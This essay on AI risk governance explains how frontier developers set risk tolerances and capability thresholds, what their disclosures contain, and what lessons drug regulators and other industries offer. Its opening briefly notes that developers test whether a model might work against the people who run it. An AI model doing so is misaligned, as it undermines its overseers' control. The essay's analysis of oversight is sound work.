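# How AI developers weigh benefits against risks, and what they disclose about it

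## What risk tolerance and risk-benefit weighing mean

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test a new model for dangerous abilities before they release it. Testers try to find out whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network, and whether it might work against the people who run it. When the tests show some danger, the company has to release the model, restrict it (for example, by blocking certain requests or admitting only vetted customers) or hold it back. If the company releases the model, someone inside it has decided that the remaining danger is acceptable or that the model's usefulness makes up for it, and most of the people exposed to the danger had no part in that decision.

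METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey of developers' policies by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes a finding from OpenAI about models like deep research, its tool for compiling long reports from the web. When tested without safeguards, these models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. That finding describes what the models can do, but whether to release the tool also depends on how likely anyone is to use that ability for harm, how much of that harm safeguards would prevent, what good the tool does, and how much danger a private company should be allowed to impose on strangers.

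### Risk, and the several things people measure under that name

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, which gives the expected harm. A 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people and a 1 in 10 yearly chance of a single death both come to 0.1 expected deaths a year. Few people would treat these risks as equal, so a useful statement of risk gives the probability and severity separately, along with the period it covers.

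Suppose a developer estimates that, without safeguards, there is a 40 in 10,000 chance each year that someone will use its new model to carry out an attack that kills 10,000 people. Filters and identity checks reduce that chance to 8 in 10,000. The risk that remains after safeguards is called the *residual risk*.

The same 8 in 10,000 is an *absolute risk* because it includes every attack made with the model, regardless of what other models exist. If three quarters of the attackers would have succeeded anyway with a rival's model, the *marginal risk*, which is the part this model adds to what existing models and tools already pose, is only 2 in 10,000. Both figures are correct, but a company that publishes only the smaller one makes the same release look four times safer. Developers also use different vocabulary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, uses "remaining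 absolute risk" for what is left after safeguards, which combines the ideas of residual and absolute risk.

*Risk tolerance* is the most risk a developer will accept. In the invented case, it might be a 5 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack on that scale. The model's absolute risk exceeds that limit but its marginal risk is within it, so a tolerance is of little use unless the developer states which kind of risk it applies to.

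A *capability threshold*, by contrast, describes an ability that triggers stronger safeguards once a model has it. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and deploy potentially catastrophic chemical or biological weapons. This threshold doesn't specify a probability of harm. A model could cross it and still pose little residual risk if the safeguards were good enough and few people wanted to misuse the model.

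In principle, a developer could derive a capability threshold from its risk tolerance. It would decide how much risk it tolerates, map the ways a model might lead to the harm, and set the threshold at the level of capability where the risk would exceed that tolerance. In practice, examples of this derivation are hard to find. METR counted capability thresholds in nine of the twelve safety frameworks that developers had published by December 2025, but the presence of a threshold is not evidence that the developer set a risk tolerance first. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) describes both the choice of appropriate thresholds and the method for setting them as unsettled.

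Some thresholds are even less direct measures of risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body, includes thresholds based on the amount of computation used in training. Computation is a proxy for capability, because models trained with more of it have so far tended to be more capable, and capability is in turn a proxy for risk.

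### A limit and a balance

Two rules can turn an estimate of risk into a decision. Under a limit, the developer releases a model only if its risk is below a set level:

release only if R ≤ T

where R is the residual risk and T the risk tolerance. Under a balance, the developer releases if the benefits justify the risks:

release if B > w × H

where B is the expected benefit, H the expected harm that remains after safeguards, and w the weight, meaning how much a unit of harm counts against a unit of benefit. Real decisions rarely reduce to one number on each side, and a developer may state its weights in words. The structure is the same either way.

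In the invented case, a yearly chance of 8 in 10,000 of causing 10,000 deaths equals 8 expected deaths a year. Suppose the model would also save 100 lives a year through better medical diagnosis. If a death caused counts the same as a life saved (w = 1), the benefit outweighs the harm by 100 to 8, and the developer releases the model. Someone else might set w at 20, arguing that the victims never agreed to the risk and that a mass killing damages a society far beyond the deaths themselves. The harm then outweighs the benefit by 160 to 100. Under an absolute risk limit of 5 in 10,000, the developer would withhold the model at either weight, however many lives it would save.

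As that last result shows, a limit has the drawback of ignoring the reason for taking the risk. It treats a model that speeds up vaccine research the same as one that writes slightly better advertising if their risks are equal. The weakness of weighing risks against benefits is that it sets no maximum risk, so a large enough promised benefit can justify any risk, and the party estimating the benefit is usually the one that will earn the revenue.

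A developer might combine the two, refusing any risk above a fixed ceiling and weighing benefits only below it. The Frontier Model Forum makes a partly similar case for thresholds, arguing that without thresholds fixed beforehand, decisions about safety measures may become more ad hoc and the trade-offs between benefits and risks harder to weigh. Safety engineers in Britain also use a standard that falls between the two rules. It requires an operator to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that further precautions would cost far more than the added safety is worth.

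Both rules depend on numbers that testing cannot supply. Better testing narrows the estimate of R or H, and proof that a model gave no help with weapons would settle much of the argument. But even if testers fixed the chance at exactly 8 in 10,000, they would not know whether T should be 5 or 10, or w 1 or 20. Those choices depend on views about how to treat people who bear a risk without sharing in the benefit, how much worse one large disaster is than many small accidents, and whether people not yet born count. A limit is no more objective than weighing benefits against risks, because anyone who sets T above zero has already decided that some danger is worth accepting for the benefits, perhaps without writing down how they weighed the two.

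Evaluators also use judgement earlier, when they interpret test results. Two honest evaluators could interpret "significantly help" differently. To address this problem, the UK Government advised developers in 2023 to define thresholds through observations specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. It acknowledged that the science of evaluation was too young for such observations to catch every risk reliably.

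People can give reasons for their choice of T or w, and others can dispute those reasons if they are written down, so the choice need not be arbitrary.

### Which document holds what

A reader looking for those reasons has four kinds of document to search.

| Document | When it appears | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | A standing policy, revised from time to time | Rules made in advance: thresholds, tests, safeguards, conditions for stopping |
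| System card | With a new model | Test results and safeguards for that model |
| Risk Report (Anthropic) | Every three to six months | An assessment of risk across the company's models, with a risk-benefit determination |
| Compliance framework | When a law calls for one | What the law requires, in the law's own terms |

AI developers' safety frameworks include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. METR describes their common purpose as keeping the risks of developing and deploying advanced models at an acceptable level, but this description doesn't specify what level is acceptable.

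A company can easily publish a framework and a system card without explaining why it judged a model's remaining risk tolerable when it decided to release the model. It writes the framework before the model exists, and the system card reports the test results. Neither format requires the explanation. Anthropic's Risk Reports, which its policy has required since February 2026, are meant to provide it through a risk-benefit determination, a reasoned conclusion on whether a model's benefits justify its risks.

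"Catastrophic risk" can cover different harms in two documents from the same company. Anthropic uses the term in its plain meaning in the Responsible Scaling Policy and deals with statutory definitions, such as the one in California's SB 53, in separate compliance frameworks.

### How developers came to promise an explanation

AI companies only recently promised to explain these decisions. In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, then the UK's Technology Secretary, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before an international summit at Bletchley Park. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did so on 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Inflection also published its policies. In a later statement to the UK Parliament, a minister said that one purpose of publication was to allow public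 scrutiny.

Alongside the replies, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a menu of good practice in nine areas, which it stressed was not policy. The document already contains most of the ideas in this section. Developers could set risk thresholds in advance, assess the residual risk once safeguards were in place, and adopt criteria for accepting it, such as "as low as reasonably practicable". Their assessments should take account of a model's potential benefits. Because the risks and benefits fall on society at large, developers might publish their thresholds so that outsiders could examine them.

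The paper sets a limit on risk and contains at least some elements of a risk-benefit balance, but it doesn't explain how the two fit together. It also uses "risk threshold" for both a cap on acceptable risk, which is a risk tolerance, and a test result that triggers extra precautions, which is a capability threshold. Later documents carried over this ambiguity.

Outside readers disagreed about the replies. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge scored them against the government's list and gave Anthropic 82% and Google DeepMind 75%. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks the development of smarter-than-human AI should stop altogether, was harsher. In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), he found none of the policies close to adequate. He thought most of the government's requests were fine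 but that some things were glaringly missing, such as independent risk assessments. He wanted panels of actuaries to estimate the risks from each company separately from "the value on offer".

His colleague Matthew Gray gave an example of why the separation matters. When asked how it monitored misuse, Google DeepMind described using the logs of AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, to add up the benefits to researchers. Gray accepted that benefits belong in the weighing, but complained that DeepMind had described them instead of answering the question about risk. One can agree with him without sharing the institute's view of AI, because weighing requires assessing both, and even a long account of the benefits doesn't show how large the risks are.

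On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies made firmer promises by agreeing to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had secured. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists signatories from China and the United Arab Emirates alongside the large American developers. METR counted four more companies by the end of 2025.

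In the text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) preserved in AGORA, the companies' central commitment is to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They commit to continue developing and deploying a model only if they assess that residual risk would stay below those thresholds, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can achieve that. They should also provide "an explanation of how thresholds were decided upon", which is the closest the text comes to requiring them to disclose the value judgement itself.

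A definition at the end weakens the promise considerably by letting companies base their thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards in place or other factors. A developer can therefore comply with the wording by setting only capability thresholds, without ever stating a risk tolerance. The text also does not require developers to explain how benefits affected a decision. It mentions benefits mainly in an aspirational pledge to build systems that help with the world's greatest challenges.

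The companies promised "public transparency on the implementation" of these commitments, except where disclosure "would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information" out of proportion to the benefit to society. The company that holds the information weighs the harm of disclosure against that benefit. Signatories should still share what they can't publish with trusted actors such as their home governments, "as appropriate". *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) discusses disclosure in the earlier stages of a model's life.

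At the time, Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed them but thought regulation would obviously have to follow. At the end of the summit, 27 nations also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK Government.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve published frameworks, suggests that Garfinkel's expectation had not come true by late 2025. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median of about 18%. The assessment acknowledges that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Its more damaging finding is that the commitments were worded so vaguely that an outsider would find it hard to predict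 what a company would decide, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

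## What a complete record of the weighing would contain

To check a release decision, an outsider must be able to apply the developer's rule to what the developer knew and see whether the result is the same. A record that allows this contains seven things: the options the developer compared, its limit on acceptable risk, its estimate of the risk, the benefits, the rule or weights that combine them, the baseline, and an account of who decided and what would change their minds. A developer can mention all seven and still disclose very little, so each needs a test of what counts as disclosing it.

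### The seven items

1. The options compared. A statement that a model's benefits outweigh its risks compares releasing it with not releasing it. A developer nearly always has other choices. It could wait three months for better safeguards, sell only to vetted customers, or leave out the feature that worries its testers. To disclose this item, the developer names the options it seriously considered, including delay and restricted release, and gives the benefits and risks of each. A bare list of rejected options doesn't explain why the developer rejected them.

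2. The limit on acceptable risk. This is the developer's risk tolerance, and it has to be specific. "No more than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that attackers use this model to kill 1,000 people or more, whatever other models exist" would do, and regulators in some older industries set limits of this kind. A capability threshold would not do, and neither would the word "acceptable". A developer that has no limit and only weighs benefits against risks can disclose that instead. The date of the limit matters, because a developer that sets it after seeing the test results can put it wherever the model happens to pass.

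3. The risk estimate and its uncertainty. For each option, the record gives the probability and severity of harm, before and after safeguards, with a range around each. Test scores alone are not such an estimate. If the developer relied on experts' judgement, it can report how many it asked and how far apart their answers were. Even a range that spans a factor of a hundred is informative. "Low" is not, since one reader will take it to mean 1 in 50 and another 1 in a million.

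4. The benefits, who receives them, and what would happen without the release. If a new model would help doctors save 100 lives a year and last year's model already helps them save 90, the release saves 10. The record has to show that subtraction. It should also identify who gains, because the people who profit from a model or enjoy using it may not be the people who die in an attack. A three-month delay usually costs three months of benefit rather than all of it. Benefits that depend on future discoveries, such as a cure the model might help to find, need a probability just as attacks do.

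5. The rule or weights. The developer explains whether it applied a limit, weighed benefits against risks or combined the two, and how much each harm counted against each benefit. Words are enough if they settle cases. "We count a death in a mass attack as ten times worse than a death from ordinary misuse" settles cases, while "we take catastrophic risks extremely seriously" does not.

6. The baseline. Benefits and harms both need a starting point, which could be a world without any such model, a world with rivals' current models, or one with the models that rivals are about to release. The developer has to name its baseline and use the same one on both sides. The invented model from earlier saves 100 lives a year and causes 8 expected deaths, or 2 if the baseline includes a rival's model. But the rival's model might also have supplied three quarters of the medical benefit, which leaves 25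 lives. The benefit is 12.5 times the harm on either baseline. A developer that sets the full 100 lives against the marginal 2 deaths would report a ratio of 50.

7. Who decided, who dissented, and what would reverse the decision. Job titles are enough. A reader needs to know whether the people who decided stood to profit from the release, whether anyone had the power to stop it, and what the strongest internal objection was. A condition for reversal has to be observable, such as "we will withdraw the model if outside testers get past its weapons filters twice in a month". Without one, the developer can treat any later evidence as consistent with its decision.

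### How medicines regulators record the same judgement

Every drug can harm someone, so drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, and they too once gave very little explanation. *EMA experience on the use of the B/R to the effect table* (Kouroumalis, 2017) quotes the one-sentence statement with which the European Medicines Agency's expert committee backed the cancer drug docetaxel in 1995. In it, the members agreed that the application contained enough clinical data to support the drug's safety and efficacy, but they didn't mention which benefits they counted, which harms worried them or what else patients could have taken.

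A 2012 US law requires the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to use a structured framework for weighing benefits against risks. FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) presents the framework as a form with five rows. The right-hand column below adds each row's nearest equivalent for an AI model.

| Row of the form | What FDA considers | Equivalent for an AI model |
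|---|---|---|
| Analysis of condition | How severe the disease is, whom it affects and how it affects their lives | The problem the model would help to solve |
| Current treatment options | How well existing treatments work, their side effects, and the patients they fail | Existing models and tools |
| Benefit | The size of the effect, how long it lasts, who gains most, and how good the trials were | Measured usefulness, and to whom |
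| Risk and risk management | How severe, likely and reversible the side effects are, and how well precautions would work | Residual risk, and tests of the safeguards |
| Conclusions regarding benefit-risk | The relative importance of benefits and risks, and whether approval needs conditions | The risk-benefit determination |

The first four rows have one column for evidence and uncertainties and another for conclusions and reasons. This separates a fact, such as the length of a trial, from the judgement that the trial was long enough. The row for current treatments also makes it hard for reviewers to leave out the baseline.

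FDA has no single limit on risk. It may accept more risk and uncertainty from a drug for a serious disease that has no good treatment, and it is likely to accept less from a preventive medicine for healthy people. Bystanders to an AI model are more like the healthy people than the patients, and some may not benefit at all. FDA faces a similar problem when it reviews opioid painkillers, and considers misuse, accidental exposure and overdose among other people as well as patients.

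FDA describes its approach as structured and qualitative. The form doesn't require numerical weights, and reviewers explain in words why the benefits do or don't outweigh the risks. A reader can learn why FDA approved a drug, but often can't tell how much more harm would have led FDA to reject it.

The European Medicines Agency took a different route to the same end with its effects table, a compact list of the benefits and harms that drive a decision. Each line gives an effect, its unit, the result with the drug and with a placebo or another treatment, and a note on the strength of the evidence. The agency published its first one in June 2015, for lenvatinib, a thyroid cancer drug. These four lines come from the version that Kouroumalis reproduces, in plainer words:

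| Effect | Placebo | Lenvatinib | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time until the cancer progressed or the patient died | 3.6 months | 18.3 months | Consistent and statistically significant |
| Median survival | Not estimable | Not estimable | Patients switched treatment during the trial, which confounds the comparison |
| Severe high blood pressure | 3.8% | 42.9% | Data from a larger group of patients support the link |
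| Deaths related to treatment | 0% | 2.3% | Few cases |

The table shows that the drug holds back the cancer for almost 15 months longer at the median, but that roughly two patients in five develop severe high blood pressure and about one in forty dies from causes related to the treatment. Someone who disagrees with the approval can point to the line they would give more weight. But the table doesn't record how many months of delay the committee thought would make up for one of those deaths.

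In the pilot described in the European Medicines Agency's *Benefit-risk methodology project* (2014), the two lead assessors would each include a table in their early reports and update it as the review went on. This timing is useful too, because reasons people write down while deciding are better evidence of how they decided than reasons they write for publication afterwards.

Assessors in the pilot rated the table 1.1 for improving clarity but only 0.4 for avoiding oversimplification, on a scale from −2 to 2. Some objected that the table didn't reflect how the committee interpreted the data, and others that the individual assessor chose which effects to include. An AI developer filling in such a table would have the same freedom to choose, and a stronger commercial reason to use it.

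### Putting numbers on the weights

Multi-criteria decision analysis adds explicit weights to the effects table. The European Medicines Agency's *Benefit-risk methodology project Work package 4 report* (2012) describes how it works for drugs. Assessors first set a scale for each effect, from the worst result they could realistically expect to the best. They convert the data to scores, typically from 0 to 100, then multiply each score by a weight and add up the results for each option. The option with the highest total has the best balance of benefits and risks, given those weights.

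Choosing the weights is the difficult part, and asking people which effect matters more tends to produce bad answers. Almost everyone would call a serious infection worse than an allergic reaction, but if a drug raises the rate of serious infections by 0.01 percentage points and the rate of allergic reactions by 30 points, the allergic reactions are the bigger concern. Swing weighting avoids this problem by asking about changes of a stated size. The assessor compares the value of moving each effect from the worst end of its scale to the best, and the weights reflect those values.

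The agency's illustrative table for belimumab, a lupus drug, gives scales for a worked example. They run from 10% of patients at worst to none at best for serious infections, and from 2% to none for hypersensitivity reactions. Suppose an assessor would most like to eliminate the infections and values eliminating the hypersensitivity reactions a quarter as much. The weights are then 80 and 20 out of 100. At the 1 mg dose, 6.8% of patients had serious infections, which scores 32, and 0.3% had hypersensitivity reactions, which scores 85. The weighted total is 0.8 × 32 + 0.2 × 85, or about 43. Placebo, with 5.2% and 0.1%, scores 48 and 95, for a weighted total of about 57. The drug therefore scores about 15 points lower than placebo on these two harms, and a full model would set that difference against the drug's benefits, scored in the same way.

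A weight can't be interpreted without its scale. If the infection scale ran only from 7% to 5%, the swing would be a fifth as large, and the assessor should give it a much smaller weight. An AI developer that said it gave "80% weight to safety" would therefore disclose almost nothing unless it also gave the range of outcomes the weight applied to.

Assessors can vary the weights to see whether the answer changes. The agency's charts use a red bar where shifting a weight by less than 5 points out of 100 would change the preferred option, yellow for 5 to 15 points, and green for more than 15. People who disagree about a weight can then see whether their disagreement would change the preferred option. Disclosing the weights also lets readers object to them. One belimumab chart is labelled "0 weight on Potential SAEs", which are possible serious harms such as tumours and opportunistic infections,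 yet the agency's table puts the 10 mg dose at the bottom of the scale for that effect.

The European Medicines Agency field-tested the modelling on five drugs then under review, and teams of four to six assessors completed each model in less than a working day. The assessors answered 20 questions comparing the modelling with their usual process, and on average rated the modelling higher on all of them. This is good evidence that the method is practical but weak evidence that it improves decisions, because assessors who had just spent a day on the exercise with its designers may have been inclined to rate it kindly. An expert working group at the agency recommended a structured and mainly qualitative approach, and the 2012 report reserves full models for difficult or contentious cases, such as those where benefits and risks are closely balanced.

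The 2012 report also includes a twelve-step checklist that covers most of the seven items without requiring a numerical model. The checklist has steps for alternatives, trade-offs, uncertainty and the decision maker's tolerance of risk. The last step is to compare the decision with similar past ones, which would be a useful addition to an AI developer's record. For example, a company that held back one model over a risk and released the next despite the same risk would have to explain what had changed.

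Drug assessors can draw on trials that measured side effects in hundreds of patients, but AI developers can't run a trial of a catastrophe. IMI PROTECT's *Challenging scenarios for structured benefit-risk assessment*, from a European research project on medicines, warns that reliable numerical estimates become harder to derive as such difficulties build up. Explicit weights don't improve a poor risk estimate, but they let a reader see how much the conclusion depends on it.

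### A worked example

In this invented case, a developer has a new model and three options. Broad release would bring $12 billion of benefit a year, with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe. Restricted release, to vetted customers only, would bring $5 billion a year, with a 1 in 20,000 yearly chance. Delay would bring no benefit and no risk. This is a simplification, because a rival might release a similar model in the meantime.

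The developer needs a common unit to compare dollars with deaths. US agencies use the value of a statistical life, which measures what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying, not the price of any particular person's life. In an example from EPA, the US environmental regulator, each of 100,000 people would pay $100 for a reduction in risk that prevents one death among them on average. Together they would pay $10 million to save one "statistical life".

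The Department of Health and Human Services' current central estimate of the value of a statistical life is $14.1 million, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high estimate of $21.5 million (Kearsley, 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). The Department of Transportation's figure is almost the same, at $14.2 million for 2025 (*Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*, 2021, values updated March 2026).

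People can dispute these values because agencies publish them. When the Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed using twice the adult figure for children, W. Kip Viscusi of Vanderbilt University Law School commented that there was "no sound rationale" for its approach. The commission withdrew its guidance on the subject in a 2026 Federal Register notice.

Suppose the developer values a life at $14 million and the catastrophe would kill 1 million people. Broad release then causes 1,000 expected deaths a year (1 million × 1/1,000), or $14 billion of harm, so its net benefit is $12 billion − $14 billion, or −$2 billion. Restricted release causes 50 expected deaths, or $0.7 billion of harm, and has a net benefit of $4.3 billion. The table repeats the calculation for a smaller catastrophe, and for a developer that counts each death in a catastrophe ten times.

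| Deaths in the catastrophe | Weight on those deaths | Broad release | Restricted release | Delay | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | +$11.86bn | +$4.99bn | 0 | Broad release |
| 1 million | 1 | −$2bn | +$4.3bn | 0 | Restricted release |
| 1 million | 10 | −$128bn | −$2bn | 0 | Delay |

Each of the three options is the best choice in one case, although the benefits and probabilities are the same in all of them. Suppose the developer publishes those benefits and probabilities, along with the value of a life, and concludes that broad release is justified. A reader still can't tell whether broad release is the best or the worst of the three options without knowing both how many people the catastrophe would kill and how heavily the developer counts their deaths.

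The missing numbers can be approximate. With a weight of 1, restricted release becomes better than broad release once the catastrophe would kill more than about 526,000 people. At 1 million deaths, delay becomes the best option once the weight exceeds about 7. A reader who knew only that the developer assumed "tens of thousands" of deaths and weighted them at "two or three times" the ordinary value could confirm that broad release was the best option.

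The dollar value assigned to a life matters less than severity in this example, but it can still change the decision. At $13 million, slightly below the federal transport department's figure for 2023, the same three options win. With 1 million deaths and a weight of 1, broad release comes to −$1 billion and restricted release to +$4.35 billion. With the tenfold weight, they come to −$118 billion and −$1.5 billion. But at $6.6 million, the federal health department's low estimate from the same page, broad release wins even with 1 million deaths and a weight of 1, by $5.4 billion to $4.67 billion.

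A weight of 1 is no less arbitrary than a weight of 10. The value of a statistical life comes from people's choices about small risks to themselves, and 1,000 expected deaths a year among the world's 8 billion people is a small risk for each person, about 1 in 8 million. But those choices don't capture the wider damage to society when the deaths come all at once, which is a reason for a weight above 1. Someone who thinks a million deaths together are no worse than a million spread over time would keep the weight at 1. A firm limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would rule out broad release in all three cases.

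### How such records fail

A developer can fill in all seven items and still mislead readers, or itself. One common way is to report benefits without comparing them with those of the next best option. Suppose the catastrophe in the example would kill 700,000 people and the weight is 1. Broad release then has a net value of +$2.2 billion, so a developer that compares it only with delay can truthfully announce that its benefits outweigh its risks. But restricted release has a net value of about +$4.5 billion. Moving from restricted to broad release adds $7 billion of benefit and 665 expected deaths a year, or about $10.5 million per death, which is less than the value the developer itself places on a life.

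Double counting is harder to spot, and Kouroumalis gives two examples from drug effects tables. One table for an arthritis treatment had separate lines for patients who reached sustained remission (28.9% on the drug, 15.0% on placebo) and sustained low disease activity (43.8% and 28.6%). Every patient who meets the stricter standard also meets the looser one, so the table counts most of the gain twice. Another table listed longer survival as a benefit and deaths as a harm, which counts the same deaths twice.

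An AI developer could easily do the same. "Faster drug discovery", "economic growth" and "value to customers" may all include the same dollars. A developer might also run its tests with the filters switched on and then lower the resulting risk estimate again to account for them. The European agency's guidance calls for a list of the effects with a definition of each, which lets a reader catch such overlaps.

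False precision is the most awkward failure to correct, because removing an estimate can be worse than leaving it in. In its January 2026 economic analysis of a rule on gas turbines, the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone (EPA, 2026). It argued that its earlier point estimates had given the public a "false sense of precision", since they depended on uncertain links between pollution and death, on assumptions about valuing deaths, and on average values per ton that ignored local conditions. It still put the rule's costs in dollars, and estimated a net saving of between $33.8 million and $87.0 million over the first eight years at a 3% discount rate.

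*How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a rebuttal from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, calls the agency's arguments unsupported and points out that regulatory analysis has always involved uncertainty. EPA is right that single figures hide doubt, but reporting a range is a better remedy than leaving out dollar values, and EPA did that for costs. It didn't know how many turbines of one type companies would build under the rule, so it assumed two to four and reported a range. Leaving health effects in tons while costs are in dollars makes it easy for readers to count the health effects as zero.

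AI developers face a stronger form of the same temptation, because revenue and hours saved are easy to express in numbers and the chance of a catastrophe is not. A record can easily end up giving the benefits in dollars and describing the risks only in words. A single figure for the risk would also mislead. In the example with 1 million deaths and a weight of 1, restricted release comes out ahead if the chance of catastrophe under broad release is 1 in 1,000. If the chance under each option is actually a third of what the developer thinks, broad release comes out ahead, by $7.3 billion to $4.8 billion. A record that gave the chance under broad release as between 1 in 300 and 1 in 3,000 would show readers that the decision depends on where in that range the true chance lies.

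## Whether developers state how much risk they accept

A stated limit on risk, the second of the seven items, needs to specify a harm, its probability and the period it covers. If a developer leaves one of these out, it can claim that almost any decision meets the limit. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* how a developer could derive its capability thresholds and safeguards from such a limit. Most of them work at SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk.

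### From a tolerance to a safeguard

Campos and colleagues accept two ways of stating a risk tolerance. They prefer probability times severity per unit of time, such as less than an X% chance of $Y million in economic damage per year. Where severity is hard to measure, a developer can describe a scenario in words and put a number only on its probability. In their example, the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure may not exceed 10% a year. A tolerance of this second kind is easier to write but less precise, since "damage" could mean the loss of one substation or a national blackout.

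The developer then builds a risk model, a step-by-step account of how its AI model could lead to the harm, with an estimate at each step. It uses this to set two thresholds. The first is for a key risk indicator, Campos and colleagues' term for a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a set of hacking tasks. The second is for a key control indicator, their term for a measurable sign that safeguards work, such as the share of harmful requests blocked. If the AI model reaches the first threshold, its safeguards must meet the second, and if they can't, development stops until they can.

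In the invented case from earlier, suppose four groups a year would try to use the model for an attack that kills 10,000 people, and that without safeguards its help would give each group a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The chance of a successful attack in a given year is then about 40 in 10,000. If the developer tolerates a chance of 5 in 10,000, the safeguards have to stop 35 of every 40 attacks that would otherwise succeed, or 87.5%. The filters and identity checks in that case stop only 80%, so the developer can't release the model.

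The same calculation can also start from the safeguards. If safeguards can achieve at most 80%, the developer can release only models that would give each group at most a 1 in 1,600 chance of success, and that amount of help becomes the capability threshold. Any two of the risk tolerance, the capability threshold and the required safeguards determine the third. Campos and colleagues expect that developers will mostly have to treat the safeguards as fixed, because few exist against the most serious risks.

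The weakest step is turning "a 1 in 1,600 chance" into a test score. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts in several rounds, for example about which cybersecurity task a model would have to complete to raise by 10 percentage points the odds that a crime group gets malware into an S&P 500 company. The answer would be a judgement, but other experts could dispute it.

A developer that doesn't state a risk tolerance still has one, because its safeguards let some risk through. In the invented case, a rule that safeguards must stop 80% of attacks implies a tolerance of 8 in 10,000. But a reader can work that out only if they know how many groups would try and how likely each is to succeed.

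### Limits in other industries

Regulators in other industries publish the levels of risk they accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, collects examples from a range of industries and earlier surveys.

| Activity | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
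| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 a year, acceptable at 1 in a million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion a year, acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

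The aviation limit allows one such failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. Regulators agree fairly well about the risk to one person. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Maritime Organization all use 1 in a million a year in their limits on an individual's risk of death. Regulators agree much less about large accidents, and the Swiss limits for 1,000 deaths are 100,000 times stricter than the British ones, a gap too wide for engineering alone to explain.

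Even so, a published number lets readers compare a developer's risk tolerance with limits set elsewhere. The invented developer's tolerance of 5 in 10,000 a year is five times the level that British regulators of dangerous cargo call unacceptable, and it applies to an attack that kills ten times as many people. The developer would have to justify this tolerance, and it might be able to, perhaps by arguing that its model also saves many lives.

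Anyone who sets a risk limit also has to say what it covers. US rocket-launch rules once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which left the total about the same. An AI developer would have to say whether its limit applies to each model or to all of them combined, since ten models that each carry a 1 in 10,000 risk carry a combined risk of about 1 in 1,000. It would also have to state the period the limit covers. Koessler and colleagues note that twelve months would suit the business calendar, but a biological weapon may take several years to develop, so the harm could fall outside the period.

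Most regulators seem to have chosen their risk limits by copying other industries or countries. Some looked at risks people already accept, such as driving, and a few compared costs with benefits. Shipping regulators used aviation's ratio of benefits to deaths, with company revenue as the measure of benefits. Koessler and colleagues think AI may be too different from other industries to borrow their limits, and point out that revenue would leave out benefits such as basic scientific advances.

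### Whether the limit should decide releases

A developer could compare its estimate of the risk with its risk tolerance before every release, which is how most industries use risk tolerances. It could instead use the tolerance only to set capability thresholds, and base its release decisions on those thresholds.

Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in setting a risk tolerance. It is defined in terms of harm, whereas a capability threshold might flag a harmless ability or miss a dangerous one. It also puts different dangers in the same unit. Without a common unit, a company's threshold for hacking could allow a hundred times more risk than its threshold for weapons, and nobody would notice. A company that commits to a number in advance can't decide after the tests that whatever risk it found is acceptable. The number doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, so the company can look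 for better or cheaper ones.

They argue against relying on a fixed limit mainly because the risk estimates are poor. AI has caused few large incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know how people use their models, and governments, which hold intelligence about attackers. A fixed limit also gives a company a reason to underestimate its risk, which is easy to do with such uncertain methods. To make this harder, they suggest having a different assessor estimate the risk for each step of a biological attack, such as acquiring the agent or releasing it, so that no single assessor controls the total.

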